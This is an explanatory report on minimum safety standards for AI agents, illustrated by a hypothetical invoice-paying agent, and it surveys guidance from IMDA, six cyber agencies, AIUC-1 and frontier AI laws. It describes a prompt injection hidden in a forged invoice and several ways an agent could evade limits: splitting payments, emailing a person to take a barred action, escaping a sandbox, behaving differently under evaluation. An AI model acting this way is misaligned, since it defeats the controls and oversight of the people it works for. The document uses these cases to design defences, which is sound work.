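# Minimum safety standards for developers of AI agents whose capabilities may jump

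## What AI agents are made of and what a minimum standard does

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. For example, an agent with access to a booking site and a credit card can buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot can only recommend a flight. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and take over routine office work. An agent's mistakes tend to do more harm than a chatbot's, because a user can ignore a wrong answer but has to undo a wrong payment.

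A minimum standard for agents is a set of checkable requirements that every developer in scope must meet, whatever else it does for safety. Toasters and lifts have had such standards for decades, but standards for agents are harder to write because agents keep changing. An agent that passed its safety review in March may run on a much stronger model in April, under the same name and with the same permissions.

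### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical agent pays a company's bills. It reads emailed invoices, edits the ledger of what the company owes, and pays suppliers. Without a person's approval, it can make up to 20 payments a day of up to 5,000 euros each, for a daily maximum of 100,000 euros.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital and media regulator, divides such an agent into six parts, five of which are described here. The language model takes in text and produces text. The instructions set out its job and its limits ("pay only suppliers on the approved list"). Memory holds information from earlier work, such as the day a supplier usually bills. Planning is the model's ability to break a task into steps, such as matching the invoice to an order, entering it in the ledger and paying it. Tools are the software the agent acts through,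 in this case one tool each for the inbox, the ledger and payments.

The last part is protocols, which are shared formats that connect agents to tools and to each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced one of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

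The scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

### One tool call, from text to payment

The model cannot pay anyone. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it for developers. What happens when the invoice agent settles a bill of 1,840 euros is this:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts.
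2. The model outputs a structured request. It contains the name of the payment tool, an identifier for this particular call, and the inputs: the supplier and the amount.
3. Ordinary code in the developer's application reads the request and contacts the bank. The money moves at this step.
4. The code sends the bank's reply back to the model as text, together with the conversation so far.
5. The model outputs another request, perhaps to mark the invoice as paid, or a final answer that ends the loop.

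OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out much the same sequence for the models behind ChatGPT.

A developer can stop a bad action between steps 2 and 3. Before the code contacts the bank, it can compare the amount with 5,000 euros, count the day's payments and refuse the request if either is over the limit. A check like this is an execution control, a limit that software or hardware outside the model enforces. Writing "never pay more than 5,000 euros" into the model's instructions is not an execution control, because it relies on the model to comply. The model may nearly always do so, but if it outputs a request for 50,000 euros, code without a check will run it.

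OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values the code already has. The advice is meant to improve reliability, but it also helps with security. If the code looks up the supplier's bank account in the approved list, a forged invoice cannot supply a different one.

The agent's developer does not always control this checkpoint. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and one that executes code, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives details of what ran only afterwards. MCP splits the work between a client on the agent's side and a server that offers the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It only recommends ("should") that a human with the power to deny a call always be present, so an agent that makes payments without asking anybody can still conform.

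Least privilege is the precaution of giving an agent only the access its task needs, so the invoice agent can access the ledger but not the payroll. Another precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep an agent's code from affecting other systems. If the invoice agent writes a short program to read a badly scanned bill, the program runs in the sandbox, away from the company's servers.

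IMDA also separates an agent's action space from its autonomy, and a standard has to do the same. The action space is the set of actions the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to act without human involvement. Requiring a bookkeeper to approve every payment reduces the invoice agent's autonomy but does not change its action space. Removing the payment tool shrinks the action space, so the agent can work unsupervised without putting the bank balance directly at risk.

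Approval depends on a reviewer's attention, which declines with each request, whereas withholding a tool limits the agent even when nobody is paying attention. The action space can also grow very suddenly. A tool that operates a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard lets the agent attempt nearly anything a person could do at that computer, and nobody can list all of those actions.

### Who answers for what

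Four parties are involved in building and using an agent. The model provider trains and supplies the underlying model. The agent developer combines the model with instructions, tools and permissions. The deployer uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to others, and the user gives the agent tasks. For the invoice agent, these might be an AI company, an accounting software firm, a furniture wholesaler and the wholesaler's bookkeeper.

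One company often fills several roles. If the wholesaler builds the agent itself, it is both developer and deployer. If the AI company sells a finished invoice agent, it is both provider and developer. A standard therefore has to assign duties to roles, because a duty assigned to one type of company will miss other companies that fill the same role.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, was an early attempt to divide the duties. It describes a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and ends up with an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the company that built the system could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld the credit card. Each can blame the others, but if they had all agreed beforehand on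 baseline practices for each party, it would be clear who had departed from them.

The paper proposes seven such practices:

- checking that the agent suits the task
- restricting its actions and requiring approval for some of them
- setting cautious default behaviour
- making its activity readable to the user
- monitoring it automatically
- making it traceable to a responsible person
- keeping the ability to switch it off

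This list of practices covers good topics, but it is not yet a standard. Shavit and colleagues set no thresholds, raised open questions about every practice and left out protection against attackers who hijack an agent, though they expected hijacking to be a significant challenge. They also thought society might have to agree on new practices for each more capable class of systems.

### Guidance, standards, certification and law

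The white paper is guidance, which nobody has to follow and nobody checks. A technical standard is more formal. The World Trade Organization defines it as a document, approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" and with which compliance is not mandatory (reproduced by ANSI, the American standards institute, 2022). If compliance is mandatory, the WTO calls the document a technical regulation, which is a form of law.

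Certification is confirmation by an outside body that a product, process or service conforms to a specification. The US International Trade Administration lists certification and laboratory testing as forms of conformity assessment.

A voluntary standard can become binding if regulators write it into a regulation by reference. In the 2016 revision of its Circular A-119, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. People who draft a voluntary standard for AI agents should therefore word it as if a court might have to interpret it.

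They also have to choose between prescriptive and performance requirements. A prescriptive requirement specifies the method, such as "run all generated code in a sandbox", while a performance requirement specifies the result, such as "no unapproved payment above 5,000 euros". Compliance with prescriptive rules is easy to check, but a developer can satisfy the sandbox rule with a sandbox that has an open internet connection, and developers will still have to use sandboxes after something better becomes available. Performance rules let developers choose the method, and OMB tells agencies to prefer them where they can reasonably replace prescriptive rules.

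The drawback of a performance rule is that somebody has to test for the result. Testing the payment limit is simple. An inspector sends the payment code a request for 5,001 euros and checks whether the code rejects it.

Other results depend on the model. Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, to redirect what it does. For example, a forged invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to enter an extra bill in the ledger and pay it. Developers check whether such attacks work through adversarial testing (red teaming), in which people or software try to make the agent take forbidden actions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

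Suppose testers send 200 forged invoices and six lead to a payment, an attack success rate of 3%. If each attempt succeeds independently at that rate, an attacker who sends 50 forged invoices has a chance of 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, of getting at least one payment. A standard that sets a maximum success rate therefore needs to state how many attempts it assumes.

### Capability jumps and the life of a test result

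A capability jump is a large rise in what an agent can do between two safety reviews. It can come from a new model, a new scaffold, a new tool or permission, or more computing power at run time. Any of these can happen without anyone changing the invoice agent's payment limits.

A new model is the most obvious cause of a jump in an agent's capabilities. The old model could read an invoice and fill in a form. Its successor may also work out that a 12,000-euro invoice, which needs approval, can be paid without it in three payments of 4,000 euros. Each payment is within the limit, so a requirement that refers to "payments" doesn't prevent this, even if its writer meant invoices.

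A new scaffold can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. For example, the developer might add a step in which the model checks its own work, or a memory that lasts from one day to the next. Shavit and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers were already making language models more capable of independent work by adding written reasoning, code execution and web browsing.

New tools and permissions directly enlarge the action space and can sometimes undo an older limit. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is barred from taking an action, so it emails a person and persuades them to take it. If the invoice agent had an email tool, it could ask someone in accounts to release 50,000 euros.

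Someone other than the developer may add the tool. Under MCP, a server's list of tools may change over time, and the server "should" tell the agent's software about the change, but again is not required to.

More computing at run time means letting the model reason for longer or make more tool calls before it stops. An agent that leaves a task unfinished after ten steps may complete it if allowed two hundred. Allowing more steps can be as simple as changing a setting. Anthropic caps the number of rounds in the loop it runs on its own servers, while OpenAI lets a developer's application continue for as many calls as the task requires.

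The standard has to define how large a rise in capability counts as a jump. The threshold should be high enough that not every bug fix goes to review, but low enough that a new model does.

A test result describes only the agent that was tested. The same principle applies to physical products. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires every test report to state that its results relate only to the items tested. According to European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting*, a laboratory may not omit that statement even if the report gives the product's serial number and the customer agrees in writing to drop it.

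The temptation to apply results too broadly is still strong. *The Pressures of Similarity* (Bankov, 2026), an article for the American accreditation body A2LA, reports that customers increasingly ask laboratories to apply one product's results to others they describe as identical except for a label, a regional name or the firmware. Accreditation does not authorize laboratories to do this. Replacing the model inside an agent is a far bigger change than updating a router's firmware.

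A test of an agent has to cover its model version, instructions, scaffold, tools and permissions, and computing budget. If any of these changes, the 3% rate from the forged-invoice test no longer applies to the agent in use. The new rate may be better or worse, so the agent has to be tested again.

The result for the payment limit lasts longer, because the code that refuses a payment of 5,001 euros does not depend on the model. It holds for the new agent as long as nobody changes that code and the agent has no other route to the money. It is hard to be sure there is no other route when the model is sufficiently capable. The agent could split invoices or send persuasive emails, and it might also get out of its sandbox. Shavit and colleagues warned that the sandboxes of 2023 might not be well suited to containing highly capable agents.

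## What published standards and guidance for agents require

Most of the standards and guidance written specifically for AI agents appeared in 2026, and they overlap a good deal. They recommend that developers give an agent little access, enforce its limits in code, test it against attackers and keep logs. Nearly all are voluntary, and many let developers decide how much of each precaution is enough.

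### Who wrote the texts, and for whom

IMDA published the first version of its framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after more than 60 companies commented. The framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. Under its four "dimensions", an organisation should assess and limit the risks before it starts, make particular people accountable for the agent, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need to use it responsibly.

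Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework as guidance. Many of the recommendations begin with "organisations should consider", so a company that considers a sandbox and decides against it has still followed the recommendation.

The second large text comes from six cyber security agencies, two from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The document, titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in its Australian edition (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is also voluntary. Each chapter names its main audience. The design chapter is for developers, the development chapter is for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation chapters are for vendors and operators.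 A minimum standard could also assign duties by role.

AIUC-1 is a private standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that offers insurance for AI agents. No law requires companies to adopt it, but it is the only one of the three that a company can fail, because certification requires meeting a set of mandatory controls.

Some public bodies also write guidance for organisations they run or supervise. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises federal departments to keep agents mostly to narrow internal workflows and to have public servants authorise any consequential action. *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, sets out "sound practices" for financial institutions. Banks will probably find these practices harder to ignore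 than software companies find IMDA's framework, because OSFI supervises the banks.

### What work an agent may do

The six agencies give the strictest advice. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition last modified in September, includes the same advice.

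Taken literally, the agencies' advice to confine agents to low-risk work rules out the invoice agent, which can move 100,000 euros a day. But the same document recommends human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk work would never take. It also opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies evidently expect some readers to go further than they advise. They do not define "low-risk", so an auditor could not tell which work qualifies.

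IMDA lists factors for an organisation to weigh instead of setting such a rule. Some affect how bad a failure would be, such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Others affect how likely a failure is, such as the agent's autonomy and its exposure to untrusted material.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a company that automates office software, used this kind of scoring for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the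 remaining 10%, which includes security changes and the release of new software.

The case study reports annual licence savings of $121,000 but no error rate. The tiers are also debatable. Dayos puts password resets in the safest tier because they are reversible, but an attacker who talks the agent into resetting somebody else's password can do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it.

Both texts recommend starting small. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees. Employees could use the agents only on less critical systems and could not connect them to MCP servers. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved servers, before it began extending access to other agencies.

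Rules about tasks are useful when models change quickly. For example, a rule that people must approve payments still applies after a model upgrade, because payments are just as hard to reverse. However, IMDA's rule on payments is unclear. One passage lists "making payments" among the irreversible actions that call for human approval, but another describes, without objection, agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The invoice agent, which pays bills of up to 5,000 euros without asking for approval, therefore violates the first passage but complies with the second.

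### Limits in code and limits in prompts

IMDA is more definite about execution controls. It tells organisations to prefer deterministic limits, which always treat the same request the same way. If an agent should not use a tool, the developer should block the tool instead of telling the model to avoid it. If the agent has to follow a procedure, the developer should build the sequence of steps into the software. One reason IMDA gives is that different users write different prompts, whereas a control in the system applies to everybody.

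IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance. For example, harmful content takes too many forms for a fixed rule to cover, so a second model may detect it better. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review. It also suggests that software refuse an action by default if the person who should approve it cannot be reached.

A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has limits of this kind. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. An attacker who took control of the agent could not make it reveal a bank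 account number, because the agent never receives one. This description comes from the company and includes no test results.

The six agencies recommend many of the same controls, including lists of permitted tools, isolation and limits on how fast an agent can act. They group the dangers under five headings:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its task needs.
- **Design and configuration:** the developer sets the system up badly, for example by checking permissions only once, at start-up.
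- **Behaviour:** the agent reaches its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out afterwards which component caused an action.

A hypothetical case in the guidance combines several of these. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only on the first day. Later an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, but the logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name. Security engineers call this agent a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks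 into acting for them.

The remedy is to recheck permission at every request and keep the agent's access narrow. Neither measure requires the developer to know how capable the model is. The agencies also want developers to prevent agents from changing their own privileges and from writing to the systems that hold their logs. Both rules would matter more for a model that was good at getting around its limits.

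OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common flaws in web software, identifies ten risks in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, people's misplaced trust in agents, and rogue agents. The list has no pass mark, but a standard could require at least one documented test for each risk that applies to the agent.

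*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on failures that arise when agents interact, counts the OWASP list, IMDA's framework and the six-agency text among the reputable guidance for single agents. It also cautions that researchers often disagree about how to address an agent's failures, or even how to measure their frequency.

### What to test

IMDA suggests four subjects for testing before an agent goes into use. They are easiest to see with the invoice agent:

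- **Task execution:** does it pay the right supplier the right amount?
- **Policy compliance:** does it ask for approval when an invoice is above 5,000 euros?
- **Tool calling:** does it use the right tools with the right inputs, and check the ledger before it contacts the bank?
- **Robustness:** what does it do if the bank's system returns an error halfway through a payment?

IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole sequence of steps as well as the final result, in conditions close to real use. Since an agent may respond differently to the same input, testers should repeat each test and vary the data. Agents that work together need testing both separately and as a group.

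For example, the Singapore property company City Developments Limited wanted to know whether its internal agent would leak information between departments. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of the business. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked about forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages. Someone with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. The test has a clear criterion, that the restricted user must not learn the figure, so an auditor could repeat it.

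Other results in the framework are harder to use. Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. A malicious chatbot sometimes got an agent to open arbitrary web addresses. In another test, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance included irrelevant personal details in "a significant number of cases". The framework doesn't give a rate for either problem or say how high a rate should make an agent fail the test.

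The six agencies go further by advising developers to look for abilities an agent does not normally show. One technique is best-of-N sampling, in which testers run the same prompt several times and keep the best answer. Another is to give the model more computing time. The agencies also recommend evaluating an agent at different levels of autonomy and with different models, tools and access. These tests would give a developer some idea of what the agent might do after its next upgrade, although the developer cannot test it with a model that does not yet exist.

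The agencies acknowledge that the results of such tests can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies say these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This is a serious objection to any standard that relies on a test score alone, and it helps explain why they emphasize restricting access so heavily.

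Neither IMDA nor the agencies set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts. Under either text, a developer could run ten attacks, see none succeed and report that the agent had passed. If each attack had a 3% chance of success, as in the forged-invoice example, all ten would fail about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

### Identities, approvals and logs

IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity for accountability, just as people have their own accounts on ordinary computer systems. Other systems should be able to verify that identity cryptographically, and a person, a department or a supervising agent should be responsible for the agent. A central register should record every agent's identity and permissions. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA concedes that current identity systems do not handle some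 arrangements well, such as an agent that works for several people with different permissions.

Human approval needs checking too. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who approves every payment within two seconds is probably not reading the invoices. These figures are easy to collect, and an auditor could ask for them, but the framework sets no thresholds for them. A low rejection rate can also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Adding a few invoices with deliberate errors to the reviewer's queue would show whether the reviewer is catching mistakes.

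Both texts recommend extensive logs. IMDA wants failure records to be impossible to delete. The agencies want a human-readable record of each tool the agent uses, and they want a person's approval to be required before any logs are deleted. The agencies acknowledge that an agent's long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which important events are hard to find.

The texts have much less on reporting incidents to outsiders. IMDA recommends a way to report failures and a contact point for users. The agencies recommend rehearsing response procedures and sharing threat information with trusted partners. Neither text creates a duty to tell a regulator. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) includes notifying the government, but this is also voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*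 deals with the places where developers run their tests.

### A certificate from an insurance company

AIUC-1 turns similar advice into a certification that a company can pass or fail. Its controls cover six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some controls are mandatory, and others depend on what the agent does. A certificate lasts a year, with technical testing at least every quarter. It is also linked to insurance against losses that an agent causes.

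The company behind AIUC-1 gains when more businesses seek certificates and buy insurance, so it has a commercial reason to keep the standard easy. The company answers that a lax standard would lead to claims that insurers have to pay, and that an insurer that prices risk badly will not stay in business. The usual precedent is fire insurers, which funded product testing because they were paying for fire damage.

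This answer is sound for losses that the insurer pays. It is weaker where a policy caps the payout or excludes some harms, or where another company carries most of the risk. It is weakest for rare disasters, because an insurer can collect premiums for years before one happens, and the damage may fall on people who have no contract with anyone involved. An insurer's incentives are probably quite good for an agent that pays invoices, but a government would need to set its own requirements for one that could interfere with a power grid.

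Testing on a fixed schedule also leaves gaps. If a developer changes the model the day after a quarterly test, the new agent could run for three months before anyone tests it. The invoice agent's payment cap would limit losses to 100,000 euros a day, but not the number of days they continue. Quarterly testing is a reasonable way to catch gradual change and new kinds of attack. To catch sudden jumps, a standard also needs to require a test whenever the developer changes the agent.

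### The formal standards bodies

The US standards institute, NIST, launched a programme for agent standards on 17 February 2026, described in its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme's three parts are support for standards that industry develops, support for open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. On the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform the standards that industry writes.

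At its launch, the Initiative placed no requirements on developers. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned to hold listening sessions from April. NIST also co-wrote the October practices on incidents with two security agencies. These are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, rather than for, say, a small firm that builds an invoice agent on another company's model.

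Canada's national AI safety institute has published guidance on containing agents, by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre. It covers how to restrict an agent's access and limit the damage if something goes wrong, according to Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, a news report of 4 December. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. This flexibility makes the guidance useful to organisations as different as a hospital and a games studio, but two companies could both follow it and set very different limits, which a minimum standard is supposed to prevent.

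The older standards bodies have published texts that apply to agents but are not specifically about them. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI in general. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a baseline of cyber security requirements for AI models and systems, which the six agencies include in their reading list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists practical guidelines on agent security released jointly by the Chinese research institute CAICT and the company Tencent Cloud. These guidelines are closer to IMDA's framework than to a national standard. The six agencies cited "the immaturity of relevant standards" as one of the risks of using agents.

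### How much an auditor could check

The three most detailed texts compare as follows on the points a minimum standard would have to settle.

| | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that deploy agents | Developers, vendors and operators | Companies that want the certificate |
| Mandatory? | No | No | Core controls, for certificate holders only |
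| Adversarial testing | Regular red teaming, no pass mark | Red teaming before and after launch, no pass mark | At least every quarter |
| Execution controls | Preferred to prompts, especially for risky actions | Narrow access, permitted tools, isolation, rate limits | Restrictions on unsafe tool calls |
| Upgrades | Set triggers for a change review | Keep versions and be able to roll back | Next quarterly test |
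| Logging | Records that nobody can delete | Detailed logs that agents cannot alter | Logs of model activity |
| Incident reports | Internal channels and user contacts | Rehearsed response, sharing with partners | Written plans for failures |

The texts differ most in the consequences of not meeting them. A company that falls short of AIUC-1 does not get a certificate, while one that ignores the guidance from IMDA or the agencies faces no direct consequence unless a customer, insurer or regulator asks about it.

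The documents also differ in how precisely they are written. Recommendations are easiest to count in the six-agency guidance, because its advice is in bullet points. Its four chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents contain 108 recommendations. An auditor could check roughly 40 of them with a yes or no, by inspecting a setting, reading a record or attempting a forbidden action. A stricter reader might count 30 and a more generous one 50.

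Seven of the ten recommendations on privileges and authentication are checkable, including one that requires fresh proof of identity before every privileged call. None of the five on evaluating agents is checkable, so the advice that deals most directly with capability jumps is the hardest to enforce. For example, "Conduct capability evaluations continuously" does not specify which capabilities to evaluate, how often, or what result should stop a release.

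Some recommendations can be checked but are easy to meet. An auditor can confirm that a red teaming exercise took place, but as the recommendation is written, an afternoon's work by one of the developer's own staff would qualify. "Limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required" is demanding but hard to check, because the developer and the auditor may disagree about the minimum.

Better drafting would fix many of these. For the invoice agent, the rule on minimum privileges could become a written list of the systems the agent may access and a requirement that its credentials fail everywhere else. An auditor would then test whether the agent can get into the payroll system. IMDA recommends this kind of test in a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant launched with few security controls. It says testers should attempt disallowed actions to see whether the restrictions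 hold.

Standards writers need evidence about how agents behave, not just better drafting, to decide how many attacks a test should include, what success rate is tolerable and how large a change should trigger a new test. None of these texts provides much of that evidence.

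## How agent standards differ from rules on testing models

Nearly all standards for agents are voluntary. Most binding rules on advanced AI apply to the models that agents run on and the few companies that train those models. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model usually has no duties under these rules, however much power it gives the agent.

The rules rely on model-level evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or tendencies separately from any product built on it. Whether a model is covered depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications).

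### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the provider's revenue. Providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

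A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and providers may choose another. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the Code's safety chapter. A signatory writes a safety framework, tests the model, and then puts it on the EU market only if it judges the risk acceptable. The tests examine what the model can do and how it tends to behave, using methods such as benchmarks, simulations and adversarial testing. The signatory also runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets itself, for example after a certain amount of training or when the model gains new tools. It has to define at least one level of risk the model has not yet reached, and leave a margin for abilities the tests missed.

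These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

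The AI Act also regulates AI systems, which brings it closer to an agent standard. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will need human oversight. But the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. National enforcement is also behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

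### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

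When any frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a short report stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise the results of their risk assessments. They also assess their internal use of models and, by default, send the state a summary every three months.

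The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

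SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a description of how it sets its own thresholds and checks whether a model has crossed them. The law does not prescribe a test or a pass mark, so a company with lenient thresholds can comply. Outsiders can at least see how lenient the thresholds are, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the state then aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law,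 but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office and help pay for its work. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois has gone further on checking. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to have risk frameworks and yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG (2026) describes the law as based on the New York and California laws, with additional requirements.

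AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report on the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This argument is good for tests of dangerous capabilities, which soon become too easy for new models, but weaker for execution controls such as a payment limit, which do not go out of date when a better model is released.

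### Proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law of this kind, only drafts. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Another bill, the Kill Switch Act, was pending in the House in October, according to TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026).

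Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's elections, although the new Congress could pass a federal standard. Until it does, the state laws may work as a national standard because, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, many companies will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

### The companies' own frameworks

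Model providers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws. Twenty companies have committed to publishing one, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The frameworks have no legal threshold for computing or revenue, because each company decides which of its models to include. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

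Under most frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For example, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release if a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

Nine of the twelve frameworks specify when or how often the company will run tests, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that commitment, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may do much better with good tools and more attempts.

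METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how precise such a document could be. Its hypothetical developer tests its model each time effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. A model reaches one of the cyberattack thresholds if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR offers the framework as an illustration and does not endorse the numbers.

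The trigger for new tools is the closest these frameworks come to a standard for agents, but it applies only to tools that the provider gives the model. If a small software firm connects the model to a bank, the provider may never find out.

### Five differences

The two kinds of requirement differ as follows.

| | Rules on models | Standards for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Thing assessed | The model, with whatever tools the provider's testers give it | The model together with its instructions, tools and permissions |
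| Party bound | The company that trained the model | Whoever builds or runs the agent |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, major cyberattacks, loss of control | Any harm the agent's access allows, including small ones |
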